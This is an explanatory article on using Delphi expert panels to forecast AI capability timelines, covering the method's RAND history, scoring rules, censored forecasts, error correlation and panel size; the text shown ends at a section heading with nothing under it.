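# The Delphi method and forecasts of AI capability timelines: rounds, panel size and reliability

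## How a Delphi study works, round by round

The Delphi method is a way to get a joint estimate from a group of experts who, in its standard form, do not meet. Organisers put the same questions to each expert in private, return an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and ask the experts to answer again, usually over two to four rounds. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the method to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, ran experiments on how well groups of experts could predict. Two RAND staff, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey, did much to give the method its usual form. Governments, companies and medical bodies have since used it for purposes ranging from technology forecasts to clinical guidelines. A panel of five to twenty AI researchers could use it to estimate when AI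 systems will be able to do a given kind of work. How far to trust the resulting dates depends largely on how the answers change between rounds.

The method grew out of dissatisfaction with committees. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, listed three faults. A group's opinion tends to follow the member who talks most, and in the studies he reviewed, a member's influence on the group had no significant correlation with competence on the problem. Much of the talk is noise, meaning irrelevant or repeated material that hides the useful part. And the pressure to agree encourages compromise. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, added that people are reluctant to give up an opinion they have stated in public. *Qualitative Research*, a guide to consensus methods for medical researchers, describes committees in which coalitions with vested interests take over.

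A single private poll avoids all of these faults, but each panelist answers with only what they knew at the start. If one researcher knows of an unpublished result that would change everyone's estimate, the others never hear of it. Dalkey considered it a tautology that a group has at least as much information as any one of its members. He added that the group also has at least as much misinformation, a point people usually overlook. Delphi tries to let panelists share information while limiting the influence of status and pressure. Dalkey wrote in 1967 that nobody could yet tell whether it also limits the spread of misinformation.

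Four features define the method:

- Anonymity. Panelists answer privately and do not learn who gave which answer, so rank and eloquence count for less. A photograph in INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows how literally RAND took this: the participants sit in separate cubicles.
- Repeated rounds. Each panelist answers the same question more than once and can change an answer without a public retreat.
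- Controlled feedback. The organisers choose what goes back to the panel between rounds, such as the median, the spread and the reasons given, without names. This keeps out noise, and it also gives the organisers a good deal of power over what the panel thinks about.
- A statistical summary. The group's answer is a median or a mean of the final individual answers. No one has to sign a common text. Dalkey regarded a remaining spread of opinion as the normal outcome, and thought that the absence of any push for unanimity would itself reduce conformity.

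Anonymity may offer panelists little protection in a small field. A panelist known for a particular argument that AI progress will stall reveals their identity by repeating it in an anonymous comment.

### One study from start to finish

Brown illustrated the procedure with a question about the size of the world's population in 2000, which she simplified from a long-range forecasting study that RAND ran in 1964. The question is easy to frame because the answer is a number at a given date, and everyone knows roughly how a later count will settle it. Organisers who do not yet know what to ask can leave part of the framing to the panel. At TRW, an American technology company, 27 technologists each listed technical events they thought likely within twenty years, then edited the combined list. The final list had about 400 events with predicted dates.

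The organisers next choose the panel. For the population question, Brown suggested specialists in sociology, demography and population growth. She listed several ways to judge expertise, including standing among peers, years of experience, access to relevant information and self-rated competence. She called the selection an intricate problem even in a well-defined field. *The Delphi Method* (AS, 2026), a set of notes, gives the common advice of 5 to 20 people from varied institutions, but no evidence for either limit.

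In the first questionnaire, each panelist gives an estimate and, in Brown's version, rates their own competence on that question from 1 to 4 relative to the other questions in the set. Dalkey reported that RAND's experiments on questions with known answers generally found no significant correlation between a person's self-rating and their performance, although a subgroup of the relatively more confident usually did slightly but consistently better than the whole group.

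The organisers then summarise the answers by their median and their interquartile range, the span that holds the middle half. Suppose that seven panelists expect some event in 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2060. The median is 2031, the interquartile range by one common rule runs from 2029 to 2040, and the mean is 2036. If the most sceptical panelist moves from 2060 to 2100, the mean rises to about 2042 and the median stays at 2031. Dalkey reported that the median had proved the most useful of the indices RAND had tried for numerical estimates. The first-round aggregate is the mean or median of the answers panelists give before seeing anyone else's. It requires only one questionnaire, so later rounds are worth running only if they improve on it.

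In round two the panelists see the median and interquartile range of the first-round estimates, revise their own if they wish, and give their reasons. Many organisers now ask for reasons in the first round. For example, panelists who expected a small population in 2000 cited better and more widespread birth control, rising prosperity, progress in welfare and education in developing countries, and losses from war and disease. Those who expected a large one cited medical advances, resistance to birth control, improvements in agriculture, and a world government that would distribute food efficiently.

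In round three, the panelists receive a summary of these reasons along with the new median and range, and they say which arguments they find unconvincing and why. The population panel also began to forecast death and birth rates separately. It expected the death rate to fall from 19 per 1,000 people to between 10 and 17, and the birth rate to fall from 36 per 1,000 to between 15 and 26. Unlike a median alone, these ranges show how much the panelists still disagreed, and that they disagreed more about births than about deaths. At one extreme, the population shrinks by 2 per 1,000 each year, and at the other it grows by 16 per 1,000, nearly the starting rate of 17 per 1,000.

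In round four the panelists read the counter-arguments along with the majority and minority views and give a final estimate. The median of these final estimates is the group's forecast.

In other RAND versions, fewer panellists had to give reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967; the same Olaf Helmer, under his full surname) described four questionnaires in which only respondents outside the interquartile range had to defend or re-evaluate their answers. This draws out unusual knowledge where it exists, but respondents can avoid the extra work by moving towards the middle. In a panel of eight, four people fall outside the range and have this incentive, which may explain some of the narrowing in later rounds.

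The organisers also need a rule for when to stop. According to *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a bibliometric review, a study ends when the answers are stable from one round to the next, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a preset number of rounds. In *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, the rounds continue until the experts reach a satisfactory level of consensus. The consensus rule is the most doubtful one for a forecast. A panel may be stable with one camp at 2030 and another at 2060, even when each camp understands the other's case. The organisers would then stop and report two camps if they were using a stability rule, but would have to send out another questionnaire if they required consensus.

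Rounds also take time. The panels in RAND's 1964 study answered four questionnaires about two months apart, so about six months passed between the first answers and the last. That delay hardly mattered for forecasts 25 to 50 years ahead. But in a field where important results appear every few weeks, a panelist may revise a forecast in round four because of the news, and the organisers will find it hard to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the feedback.

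### The bombing-requirements experiment

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) publicly described the best-known early application, a military study that RAND had carried out about ten years earlier and kept secret. The panel had seven members, whom heise online's history column *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Taking the role of a Soviet planner, they had to choose the best set of American industries to attack and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a stated amount.

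According to Brown's summary, the experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. After the first, the organisers interviewed each expert, asking for the reasoning behind the estimate and a breakdown by industry. They held another interview after the third questionnaire, which cleared up ambiguities. The organisers therefore had far more contact with each panelist than a modern online study allows, and could find out whether two experts who gave different numbers were answering the same question.

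The seven participants' estimates converged a great deal. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. By the final round, according to Brown, the largest answer was about three times the smallest. The column in heise online gives a narrower final range of 167 to 360 bombs, a ratio closer to 2 to 1.

The experts reached similar totals but disagreed on which industries to bomb. Brown reports that their chosen target systems were quite distinct, with only the steel industry common to all of them. A decision-maker who saw only the final range would have overestimated how much the experts agreed.

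No one could say whether the final range was closer to the truth than the first answers, because there was no true value to compare it with. The study also had no second panel that answered five times without feedback, so it cannot show why the answers moved. Dalkey later named three possible causes (social pressure, second thoughts and information from other panelists) but said he could not yet tell how much each contributed. He thought one of the most valuable products of the exercise was the outline of a model of strategic bombing, which emerged from the experts' explanations and which RAND later worked out in detail.

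### Forecasts and recommendations

There are two kinds of Delphi study. Some panels estimate a fact or a future event, and researchers can eventually compare the estimate with the actual answer. Other panels settle what ought to be done, in which case there may never be an answer to compare with.

Brown describes two studies from 1966 that show the contrast. Robert Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of that year, and within months the published figures showed how far off each forecast was. At the University of California, Los Angeles, a panel considered nearly a hundred proposals for changing American schools, from new curricula to automated teaching, and divided an imaginary five-year budget of ten billion dollars among them. No later statistic could show that the panel should have divided the money differently.

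Most Delphi studies in medicine are of the second type. *Qualitative Research* gives the aim of consensus methods as finding out how far experts or lay people agree about an issue, and a RAND methods manual also traces Delphi to the wish to explore whether experts have reached consensus. For that purpose, a narrow final spread is itself a result. If a guideline committee wants to know whether clinicians can support a recommendation, the panel's agreement is direct evidence that they can.

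When a panel is making a forecast, agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the spread of answers shrinks with every round in most cases. If panels nearly always converge, convergence on a particular date is little evidence for that date. Dalkey had conceded the year before that where nobody can check the answers, all one can say is that opinions do converge.

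The early Delphi literature blurs the difference between agreement and accuracy. Dalkey and Helmer described the method as a way to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts", and Dalkey's 1967 paper uses "reliability" for the range of the estimates, so a panel counts as more reliable when its members agree more. Modern readers will tend to take "reliable" to mean that the estimates are accurate or that another panel would produce the same result, but agreement within one panel establishes neither. Long-range technology forecasts are especially open to this confusion because, although they can be checked in principle, for years the organisers can measure only agreement.

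### Variants

Real-time Delphi has no separate rounds. Panelists enter estimates on a web page, immediately see the current distribution of answers, and can return to revise theirs at any time. This saves months and suits busy people, but according to AS, the organisers lose the chance to sort and explain the reasons before the panel sees them. Early participants may also have an outsized influence, since everyone who arrives later sees their answers. Unless the software records each person's estimate before displaying the others', the study has no true first-round aggregate, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the feedback helped.

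In estimate-talk-estimate, participants make a private estimate, talk, and then make a second private estimate, though some writers use the name for Delphi in general. Talking clears up technical misunderstandings faster than written comments do, but it brings back some of the risk from dominant speakers. A mini-Delphi fits the same sequence into one meeting, where people write down an estimate, see the results, discuss them and write down another. According to AS, this takes under two hours.

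The IDEA protocol is a more tightly specified relative of the Delphi method. Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed it largely for problems in conservation and biosecurity. The letters stand for its steps. Panelists investigate the question and answer privately, discuss the anonymous results with a facilitator's help, and estimate again in private. The organisers then aggregate the second answers, usually with equal weights. When the question asks for a quantity, each panelist gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first is meant to stop people from fixing on one number and drawing a narrow band around it. The discussion is meant to share evidence and make sure everyone reads the question the same way, and the facilitator does not steer it towards agreement.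 Several teams have since compared IDEA panels' answers with what happened.

In all of these designs, panelists make their final estimates privately. The designs differ in how panelists learn from one another, and so in how much social influence they reintroduce.

### Capability timelines

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI will first be able to do a stated thing. The simplest form is a single year, but a probability distribution, which attaches a probability to each of several dates, is more useful. In 1967, Dalkey described a typical exercise that already included questions about both when a technology will arrive and how likely it is to have arrived by a given date.

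Suppose a panelist gives a capability a 10% chance of existing by the end of 2028, 35% by 2030, 60% by 2035 and 80% by 2045. Drawing a straight line between the 2030 and 2035 estimates gives a 50% date of 2033, the year by which the panelist considers the capability as likely as not to exist. The remaining 20% covers dates after 2045 and the possibility that it never happens. A single answer of "2033" would leave out these other probabilities.

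The choice matters again when the organisers combine the answers. Imagine five panelists, three of them nearly certain that the event will come in 2030 and two nearly certain that it will come in 2060. The median of their 50% dates is 2030. Averaging their probabilities year by year instead gives about a 60% chance that the event comes by the end of 2030 and about a 40% chance that it doesn't come until 2060. Both are fair summaries, but a reader who sees only the median would plan very differently from one who sees the average. One advantage of the median is that it can still be calculated when a minority of panelists answer "never", whereas a single "never" leaves the mean date undefined.

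Repeated rounds don't help if the panelists have different events in mind. The question "When will AI do research?" could refer to many events. "AI" could mean one model or a large system of models with human supervisors. "Do" could mean carrying out assigned experiments or choosing what to investigate. "Research" could mean a literature search, a conference paper or a decade-long programme in biology. The date could be that of a private demonstration, a public announcement or a product that others can buy. One panelist might answer 2026 and another 2050 without disagreeing about what will happen, while two who both say 2032 may have quite different expectations. Showing panelists the median and range will still pull such answers together.

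A question can be settled only if it fixes each of these points. For example, panelists could estimate, for each of several years, the probability that an AI system will have passed the following test by 31 December. The system receives 20 written research questions in machine learning that its developers have not seen, each of which would occupy a team of specialists for about six months. It must turn them into finished papers without further human help and within a computing budget stated in advance. It passes if, for at least 10 of the questions, two out of three reviewers who do not know the author judge the paper fit for a named leading conference.

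Even this version depends on somebody running the trial. If nobody does, the literal answer is "no" however capable the systems have become, so panelists who foresee this will be forecasting whether testing organisations will run the trial as well as how AI will progress. The organisers can name a small group of judges to decide, from the evidence available by then, whether a system would have passed. This brings back some of the judgement that the precise wording was meant to remove, but it keeps the forecast closer to the capability.

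Even with a precise trial, an AI system might also pass by writing competent but unimportant papers, when the people who asked the original question wanted to know about discoveries that would change a field. A panel can partly guard against this by forecasting several linked questions of increasing difficulty. But each extra question takes panelists' time in every round, and Brown, writing about populations and birth rates, warned that subsidiary questions could make the procedure cumbersome.

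## Measuring agreement and error, and what feedback can change

Feedback can make a panel's forecasts agree more without making them more accurate, and simple arithmetic shows when this happens. Organisers of a capability forecast may still be tempted to use agreement as a substitute for accuracy, because they can't measure accuracy until the event happens.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose five panelists estimate some quantity at 60, 90, 110, 150 and 300. With so few answers, the interquartile range, which measures their spread, depends on the rule for finding the quartiles. One common rule leaves out the median and takes the midpoint of the two answers on each side, which gives quartiles of 75 and 225 and a range of 150. Another counts the median in both halves, which gives quartiles of 90 and 150 and a range of 60. A study that defines consensus as a range below 100 could therefore stop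 or continue depending on its software's default. Organisers of a small panel can avoid the problem by publishing every answer.

Percentage agreement is the share of panelists who give the same answer or fall within a stated band. It suits recommendations and yes-or-no questions. For numbers, the organisers' choice of band can determine the result. In the same panel, 40% of the answers lie within 25 of the median, 60% within 40 and 80% within 50. For dates, a band of five years either side of the median is generous for an event the panel expects in 2030 and strict for one it expects in 2070. A proportional band, such as half to twice the median waiting time, treats near and distant events more evenly.

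Stability describes how little a panel's answers change between two successive rounds. Organisers can report the share of panelists who changed their answers, the average size of the changes, or the shift in the median, but it is better to report more than one. If one panelist moves from 2030 to 2045, another moves from 2045 to 2030, and the other panelists keep their answers, the median and the spread stay the same even though two forecasts have changed by 15 years.

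None of these measures shows how uncertain each panelist is. Five people could all give 2035 as their 50% date while each considers 2028 and 2060 quite possible. *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) describes experiments in which students estimated figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa. In two of the experiments, Dalkey asked for three values per question, with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the truth lay below them, and added up the students' individual distributions. The standard deviation of the combined distributions was on average three times that of the single-number estimates. Anyone who reads the interquartile range of best guesses as the range where the truth probably lies will be overconfident.

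### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure of error for a quantity is the absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the truth. If the truth is 100, an estimate of 50 is off by 50 and an estimate of 200 is off by 100. The log error, which is the absolute value of ln(estimate/truth), is 0.69 for both, because both are wrong by a factor of two. Dalkey scored his groups by log error. His students' answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, and the logarithms of the answers roughly followed a bell curve, which suggested that the students were thinking in ratios. For timelines, the ratio must compare waiting times counted from the day of the forecast. If a panel expects an event in 4 years and it takes 8, the log error is 0.69.

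Percentage error also lets organisers compare questions in different units, but it is lopsided. A positive estimate can be at most 100% too low but many thousands of percent too high. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, calculated percentage errors for 10,189 estimates by experts in 40 panels. The running average never settled because occasional enormous errors kept pushing it up.

The Brier score is the usual measure of error for forecasts of whether an event will happen by a deadline. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the difference gives panelists a reason to state the probability they believe. A panelist who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to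 p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. If organisers used the absolute difference instead, a panelist who believed 60% would get the best expected score by saying 100%.

Organisers check intervals by counting how often they contain the true answer. A panelist's 90% intervals should contain it about nine times in ten. Cooke uses a more demanding version, in which experts give the values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. An expert's "statistical accuracy" is the probability that someone with correct probabilities would depart from those shares by at least as much as the expert did. Organisers can learn little from a handful of questions. An overconfident panelist whose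 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of getting nine or more out of ten. Coverage also doesn't account for width, so a panelist can do well with intervals too wide to be useful.

A forecast that spreads probability over many dates needs a score that covers the whole spread. The quantile score, also known as the pinball loss, evaluates one date at a time. If a panelist's 90% date is 2040 and the event comes in 2045, each of the five years adds 0.9 points, for a total of 4.5. If the event comes in 2035, each year adds only 0.1 points. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers every date. With yearly forecasts, the organisers check at the end of each year whether the event has happened, calculate the Brier score for the panelist's probability that it would have happened by then, and add up the scores. The total is in years, and it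 equals the absolute error for a panelist who names one date with complete certainty.

Three imaginary panelists show how the measures differ. At the end of 2026, each forecasts when a capability will arrive. Ana gives the same probabilities as the panelist in the earlier timeline example: 10% by the end of 2028, 35% by 2030, 60% by 2035 and 80% by 2045, with straight lines in between. Her 50% date is therefore also 2033. Ben is certain the capability will arrive in 2033, and Carla is certain it will arrive in 2040. It arrives in 2032.

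| Measure | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of the 50% date, in years | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Log error of the waiting time | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Average Brier score for 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2045 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.25 |
| CRPS, added up to 2045, in years | 2.1 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

Ben does best because his confident guess was nearly right. If the capability had arrived in 2036, his CRPS would have tripled to 3.0, while Ana's would have risen only from 2.1 to 2.3. Over many questions, being this certain would hurt Ben's score much more than it does in this table.

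### Scoring an event that has not happened yet

Now suppose the capability has not arrived by the end of 2030. Statisticians call this a right-censored case, because we know only that the date falls after the cut-off. Ana's 50% date of 2033 is neither right nor wrong yet. It would not be wrong even if the capability were still missing on 1 January 2034, because she gave even odds that it would arrive later than that. A forecaster's 50% dates can be tested only as a group. If twenty of them have passed, about ten of the events should have happened, and if the events are independent, anything from 6 to 14 would be unsurprising. The range is wider for AI capabilities that depend on the same advances, because they tend to arrive together or not at all.

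The organisers can already score the probabilities Ana gave for dates that have now passed. Her 10% for 2028 scores 0.01 and her 35% for 2030 scores 0.12. Levermore (2023) calculated a Brier score for the median forecasts AI experts made in 2016 for various narrow tasks, then scored the same forecasts again with every date moved earlier or later by a factor of 1.5. This comparison can show whether the experts generally set their dates too early or too late, as well as how far off they were.

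Scoring only the events that have happened can make a panelist look more accurate than they are. Suppose a panelist says that each of ten capabilities will take 4 years, and after 5 years three of them exist. Scored on those three alone, the panelist looks excellent, because the seven failures are left out. This can exclude a lot of data. In an example in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), only about 21% of 10,000 forecast cases had resolved by the cut-off.

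A better approach is to add up the yearly Brier scores and stop at the cut-off. This is a simple case of the threshold-weighted CRPS described in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. In that paper's terms, a rule is "locally proper" if it encourages forecasters to state their real beliefs about the period up to the cut-off, whatever they say about later dates. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) starts by converting the forecast into probabilities for what an observer at the cut-off could see. Ana's forecast becomes a set of probabilities for the dates up to 2030, plus a 65% chance of "not yet", and the organisers then apply an ordinary proper score.

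Both methods leave later dates unscored, so early scores on a single slow event favour forecasters who gave later dates. With no event by the end of 2030, Ana's running total is 0.19, while Ben and Carla both have a perfect score of zero. Ana is behind both of them, even though her forecast may turn out to have been the most sensible. Nobody can yet tell whether Ben's 2033 or Carla's 2040 is the better forecast.

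Some published scoring rules for unresolved events give forecasters an incentive to misreport their beliefs. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a survival-CRPS that works like the ordinary CRPS if the event has happened and otherwise penalises only the probability placed before the cut-off. The paper claimed that this rule is proper, but *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* lists it as improper. If the event comes early, probability placed on distant dates worsens the score. If the event has not happened by the cut-off, that probability scores no better than probability placed on the day after the cut-off. A forecaster who knows the cut-off therefore does best by moving all the probability that falls after it to the first day after it. A panel that used this rule would reward short timelines for no good reason.

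### Convergence without accuracy

Suppose the true value in the earlier example, with estimates of 60, 90, 110, 150 and 300, is 100. The panelists see the median of 110. Those at 60, 150 and 300 each move halfway towards it, and the other two keep their answers, so the second-round estimates are 85, 90, 110, 130 and 205.

Agreement increased by every measure in the second round. The range of answers fell from 240 to 120, and the interquartile range shrank under either rule. The mean individual error also fell, from 62 to 34, and the mean answer moved closer to the truth, from 142 to 124. But the median stayed at 110, so if the organisers report the median, as most Delphi studies do, the second questionnaire did not change the group's forecast.

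If panelists revise their answers only by moving towards the median, the median of an odd-sized panel cannot change. It is one panelist's own answer, and the others either stay on the same side of it or, if they move the whole way, land on it. In an even-sized panel, the median is the midpoint between the two central answers, so it can shift a little if those two panelists move by different amounts. With answers of 60, 100, 140 and 300, for instance, the median is 120. If only the panelist at 140 moves halfway to the median, to 130, the median falls to 115.

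Convergence alone does not explain why the mean improved. If the truth had been 160 and the panelists had made the same revisions, the spread would have shrunk by the same amount, but the error of the mean would have doubled from 18 to 36. The organisers cannot distinguish the two cases from the answers alone.

Dalkey found a weaker version of this in his experiments. In the first round, questions with a wider spread of answers had larger errors on average, although the correlation across questions was only 0.26. Feedback then shrank the spread by more than it reduced the error, so the same spread went with a larger error in round two than in round one. From this he concluded that the students had converged too much. For organisers who want a rough warning of error, the first-round spread is therefore a better guide than the second-round spread.

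Agreement among experts seems no more dependable. Cooke compared 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten questions with known answers, and concluded that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. One of his measures was whether the experts' 90% intervals contained or missed the true value together. Experts who agreed more with their colleagues tended to be more accurate in panels that were generally accurate, but less accurate in panels that were not. A reader would therefore need to know how accurate a panel was before interpreting its agreement.

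### Which revisions help

In an odd-sized panel, the median moves only if somebody crosses it or the person in the middle changes their answer. Numerical feedback gives people little cause to do either, as it only shows those far from the median how far out they are. Sharing reasons can move the median. If the panelist at 150 reads an argument that everyone had overlooked and drops to 95, the answers become 60, 90, 95, 110 and 300, and the median falls from 110 to 95. The error halves from 10 to 5. A bad but persuasive argument can just as easily increase the error. If the panelist at 90 instead moves to 120, the median rises from 110 to 120 and the error doubles to 20.

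The group's mean can improve without anyone crossing over, provided that the right people change their answers. Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answers, and "swingers", who changed them. The group's mean always lies between the means of these two subgroups. Suppose the holdouts' mean is closer to the truth than the group's mean is. If the swingers' mean then moves towards the group's mean, the group's mean moves towards the holdouts' mean but cannot pass it. The group's mean therefore ends up closer to the truth than it began, even if it overshoots the truth on the way.

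In the five-person panel, the two holdouts are at 90 and 110, with a mean of 100. The three swingers are at 60, 150 and 300, and their mean falls from 170 to 140 after feedback. If the true value is 100, the holdouts' mean is exactly right and the group's mean moves toward it. If the true value is 160, the swingers' initial mean was much closer than the holdouts', and their revisions move the group's mean further from the truth.

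So feedback helps if the more accurate panelists are also the more stubborn ones. They might be, since people who know a subject well may feel less need to defer to a number on a questionnaire. In Dalkey's experiments, the holdouts did tend to be more accurate in the first round. But the likelihood that a student would change an answer also rose almost linearly with its distance from the median, up to about twice the distance between the median and the quartile. Many holdouts were therefore simply people whose first answers were near the median. Such answers are more likely to be accurate when errors scatter evenly around the truth, but more likely to be wrong when most of the panel shares a mistake. If the truth in the example were 300, the one panelist who knew it would retreat to 205, and the mean would move further from the truth, falling from 142 to 124.

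The holdout model explained only part of the improvement that Dalkey saw. If convergence were the only cause, holdouts who were more accurate than their group in round one would still be so in round two, yet the number of cases in which the whole group beat the holdouts rose from 94 to 125. He also found that among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. He described a strong "pull of the median" and a weaker pull of the true answer, as if reconsidering brought out knowledge that the students had not used the first time, though he could not explain how. One way he proposed to weaken the median's pull was to tell each respondent only where their answer ranked within the group, so that outliers would know they were outliers but have no number to copy.

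A first-round median that is nearly right can hardly improve and can easily get worse. Dalkey found that the groups with the smallest first-round errors moved away from the truth on average. Controlled experiments can test how often the gains outweigh such losses by comparing panels that receive feedback with panels that only answer again.

### What a larger panel adds

Asking more people can also improve a forecast. If panelists' errors were independent, the average of 20 forecasts would have a quarter of the error variance of the average of five. But experts' errors are rarely independent. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) quotes Winkler's explanation that experts often share training, data and analytical tools.

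Suppose each of n panelists has the same error variance, σ², and each pair of errors has the same correlation, r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n individual variances plus the n(n − 1) covariances, each of which is rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent panelists would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size, the number of independent panelists who would be as precise as the actual panel:

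m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this kind of limit for errors that follow a joint bell curve and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". The values of r in the following table are illustrative, and none comes from a panel of AI researchers.

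| Correlation between errors | 5 panelists | 10 panelists | 20 panelists | 50 panelists | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If panelists' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of five has a typical error about 66% as large as one panelist's. A panel of ten lowers this to 61%, and forty more panelists lower it only to 56%. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) explained geometrically why one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

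Hogarth had taken a different approach in 1978, asking how well the average answer of n experts would correlate with the truth across many questions. He assumed that each expert's answers had a correlation of v with the truth and ρ with every other expert's answers. The average then has a correlation of v × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]) with the truth. With v at 0.5 and ρ at 0.3, five experts reach 0.75, ten reach 0.82, and a panel of any size stays below 0.92. Broomell and Budescu point out that the expression under the root has the same form as Clemen and Winkler's effective number.

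Hogarth's analysis also implies that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation can improve a panel's forecast more than adding one with a better individual record. If two panelists each have a typical error of 10 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a typical error of 9.5 years. If one of them is replaced by someone with a typical error of 12 years whose errors are unrelated to the other panelist's, the typical error of the average drops to 7.8 years.

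The same applies to recruitment. If a panel has five researchers from each of two laboratories, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a laboratory and 0.1 between laboratories, its effective size is 2.56. An eleventh member from either laboratory raises this to 2.57. An equally accurate outsider, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with everyone else's, raises it to 2.88. But even outsiders may not help much if everyone relies on the same evidence. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between pieces of evidence is central to how closely experts agree. If benchmark scores, revenue and published results all rise together, two researchers who weigh them very differently will still arrive at similar forecasts.

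A realistic value of r is hard to establish. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.60 among thirteen *Time* magazine staff who predicted its advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between the judgements themselves, which would be high even among excellent experts with unrelated errors, because good estimates all rise and fall with the true values. Cooke avoided this problem by recording where the true value fell in each expert's distribution, which gave an average correlation between experts of 0.39. The formula would then give ten experts an effective size of about 2.2, although his percentile positions are not quite the errors that the formula describes.

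The formula applies only to a plain average of errors with a finite variance. Where a few estimates are very wrong, adding people can make the average worse. In Cooke's 40 panels, the percentage error of the averaged best guesses rose slightly with the number of experts. Cooke also reports that in 49 panels from earlier work, the averaged best guesses had a mean error of 1,472 times the true value, though a few extreme cases must account for most of that figure. The median of the experts' combined probability distributions had a mean error of 3.8 times the true value. For timelines, organisers can reduce the effect of extreme estimates by working with the logarithms of waiting times, or by asking for full distributions and combining those.

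Feedback draws panellists' answers together, which raises the correlation between their final errors, but it also makes the typical panellist more accurate. If everyone adopted the first-round median, the effective panel size would fall to one, although the group's forecast would be no worse than before. The formula is therefore most useful for the first-round aggregate, where it shows how much organisers gain by inviting more people.

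### Differences between panels

How much would the result have changed if the organisers had invited ten different people? Suppose, again for illustration, that researchers' 50% dates for some capability have a median of 8 years from now, and that the natural logarithms of their waiting times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. About two thirds of them would answer between 3.6 and 17.8 years. The organisers draw ten researchers at random and report their median answer.

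For a bell curve, the standard error of the median of n independent draws is approximately 1.25 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. Here that is 0.32 on the log scale. Moving 1.96 standard errors in each direction means dividing and multiplying 8 years by 1.86, so about 95% of such panels would report a median between roughly 4.3 and 14.9 years. At the end of 2026, one panel could publish a date of 2031 and another a date of 2041, even if both used the same method and drew from the same community. In half of all pairs of panels, the larger median would be more than 1.35 times the smaller.

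With five panelists the 95% range widens to 3.3–19.3 years, and with 20 it narrows to 5.2–12.4. A panel of 50 would usually land between 6.1 and 10.6. Adding panelists therefore keeps improving repeatability well beyond the point where the effective-size table flattens out. These figures also assume random recruitment, and Dalkey doubted that anyone ever chooses a small advisory group at random. If two organisers each recruit through their own acquaintances, their panels could differ by considerably more.

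The figures in the table level off because they include errors that all researchers share. Each panelist's error has a private part, which differs from person to person, and a shared part, which might come from a trend that the whole field misreads. Averaging reduces only the private part. When organisers compare two panels from the same field, the shared part cancels out because it is in both results. Panels of 500 researchers would therefore agree almost perfectly on 8 years even if the capability in the example really takes 20.

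To combine the two calculations, suppose the correlation between errors is 0.3 and the spread of 0.8 that the organisers see among panelists is the private part of their error. The shared part then has a standard deviation of 0.52 on the log scale. For a panel of ten with a median of 8 years, a 95% range for the actual arrival would be roughly 2.4 to 26.6 years. A panel of unlimited size would narrow the range only to about 2.9 to 22.3 years.

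Organisers cannot estimate r from the spread of answers to a single question, because a shared error does not change the spread. They need a series of questions whose correct answers have since become known. Dalkey had the correct answers to his almanac questions, and he compared the errors of the group medians with those that chance alone would produce in groups of 14 whose answers were centred on the truth. The actual errors were considerably larger, which he took as a sign that bias, as well as chance in the selection of members, contributed to them.

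## Controlled experiments on rounds, feedback and panel size

In most controlled experiments since 1968, feedback has helped, but panelists who see only one another's numbers usually gain little from it. The evidence on how many rounds to run and how many people to invite is much weaker.

### RAND's almanac experiments

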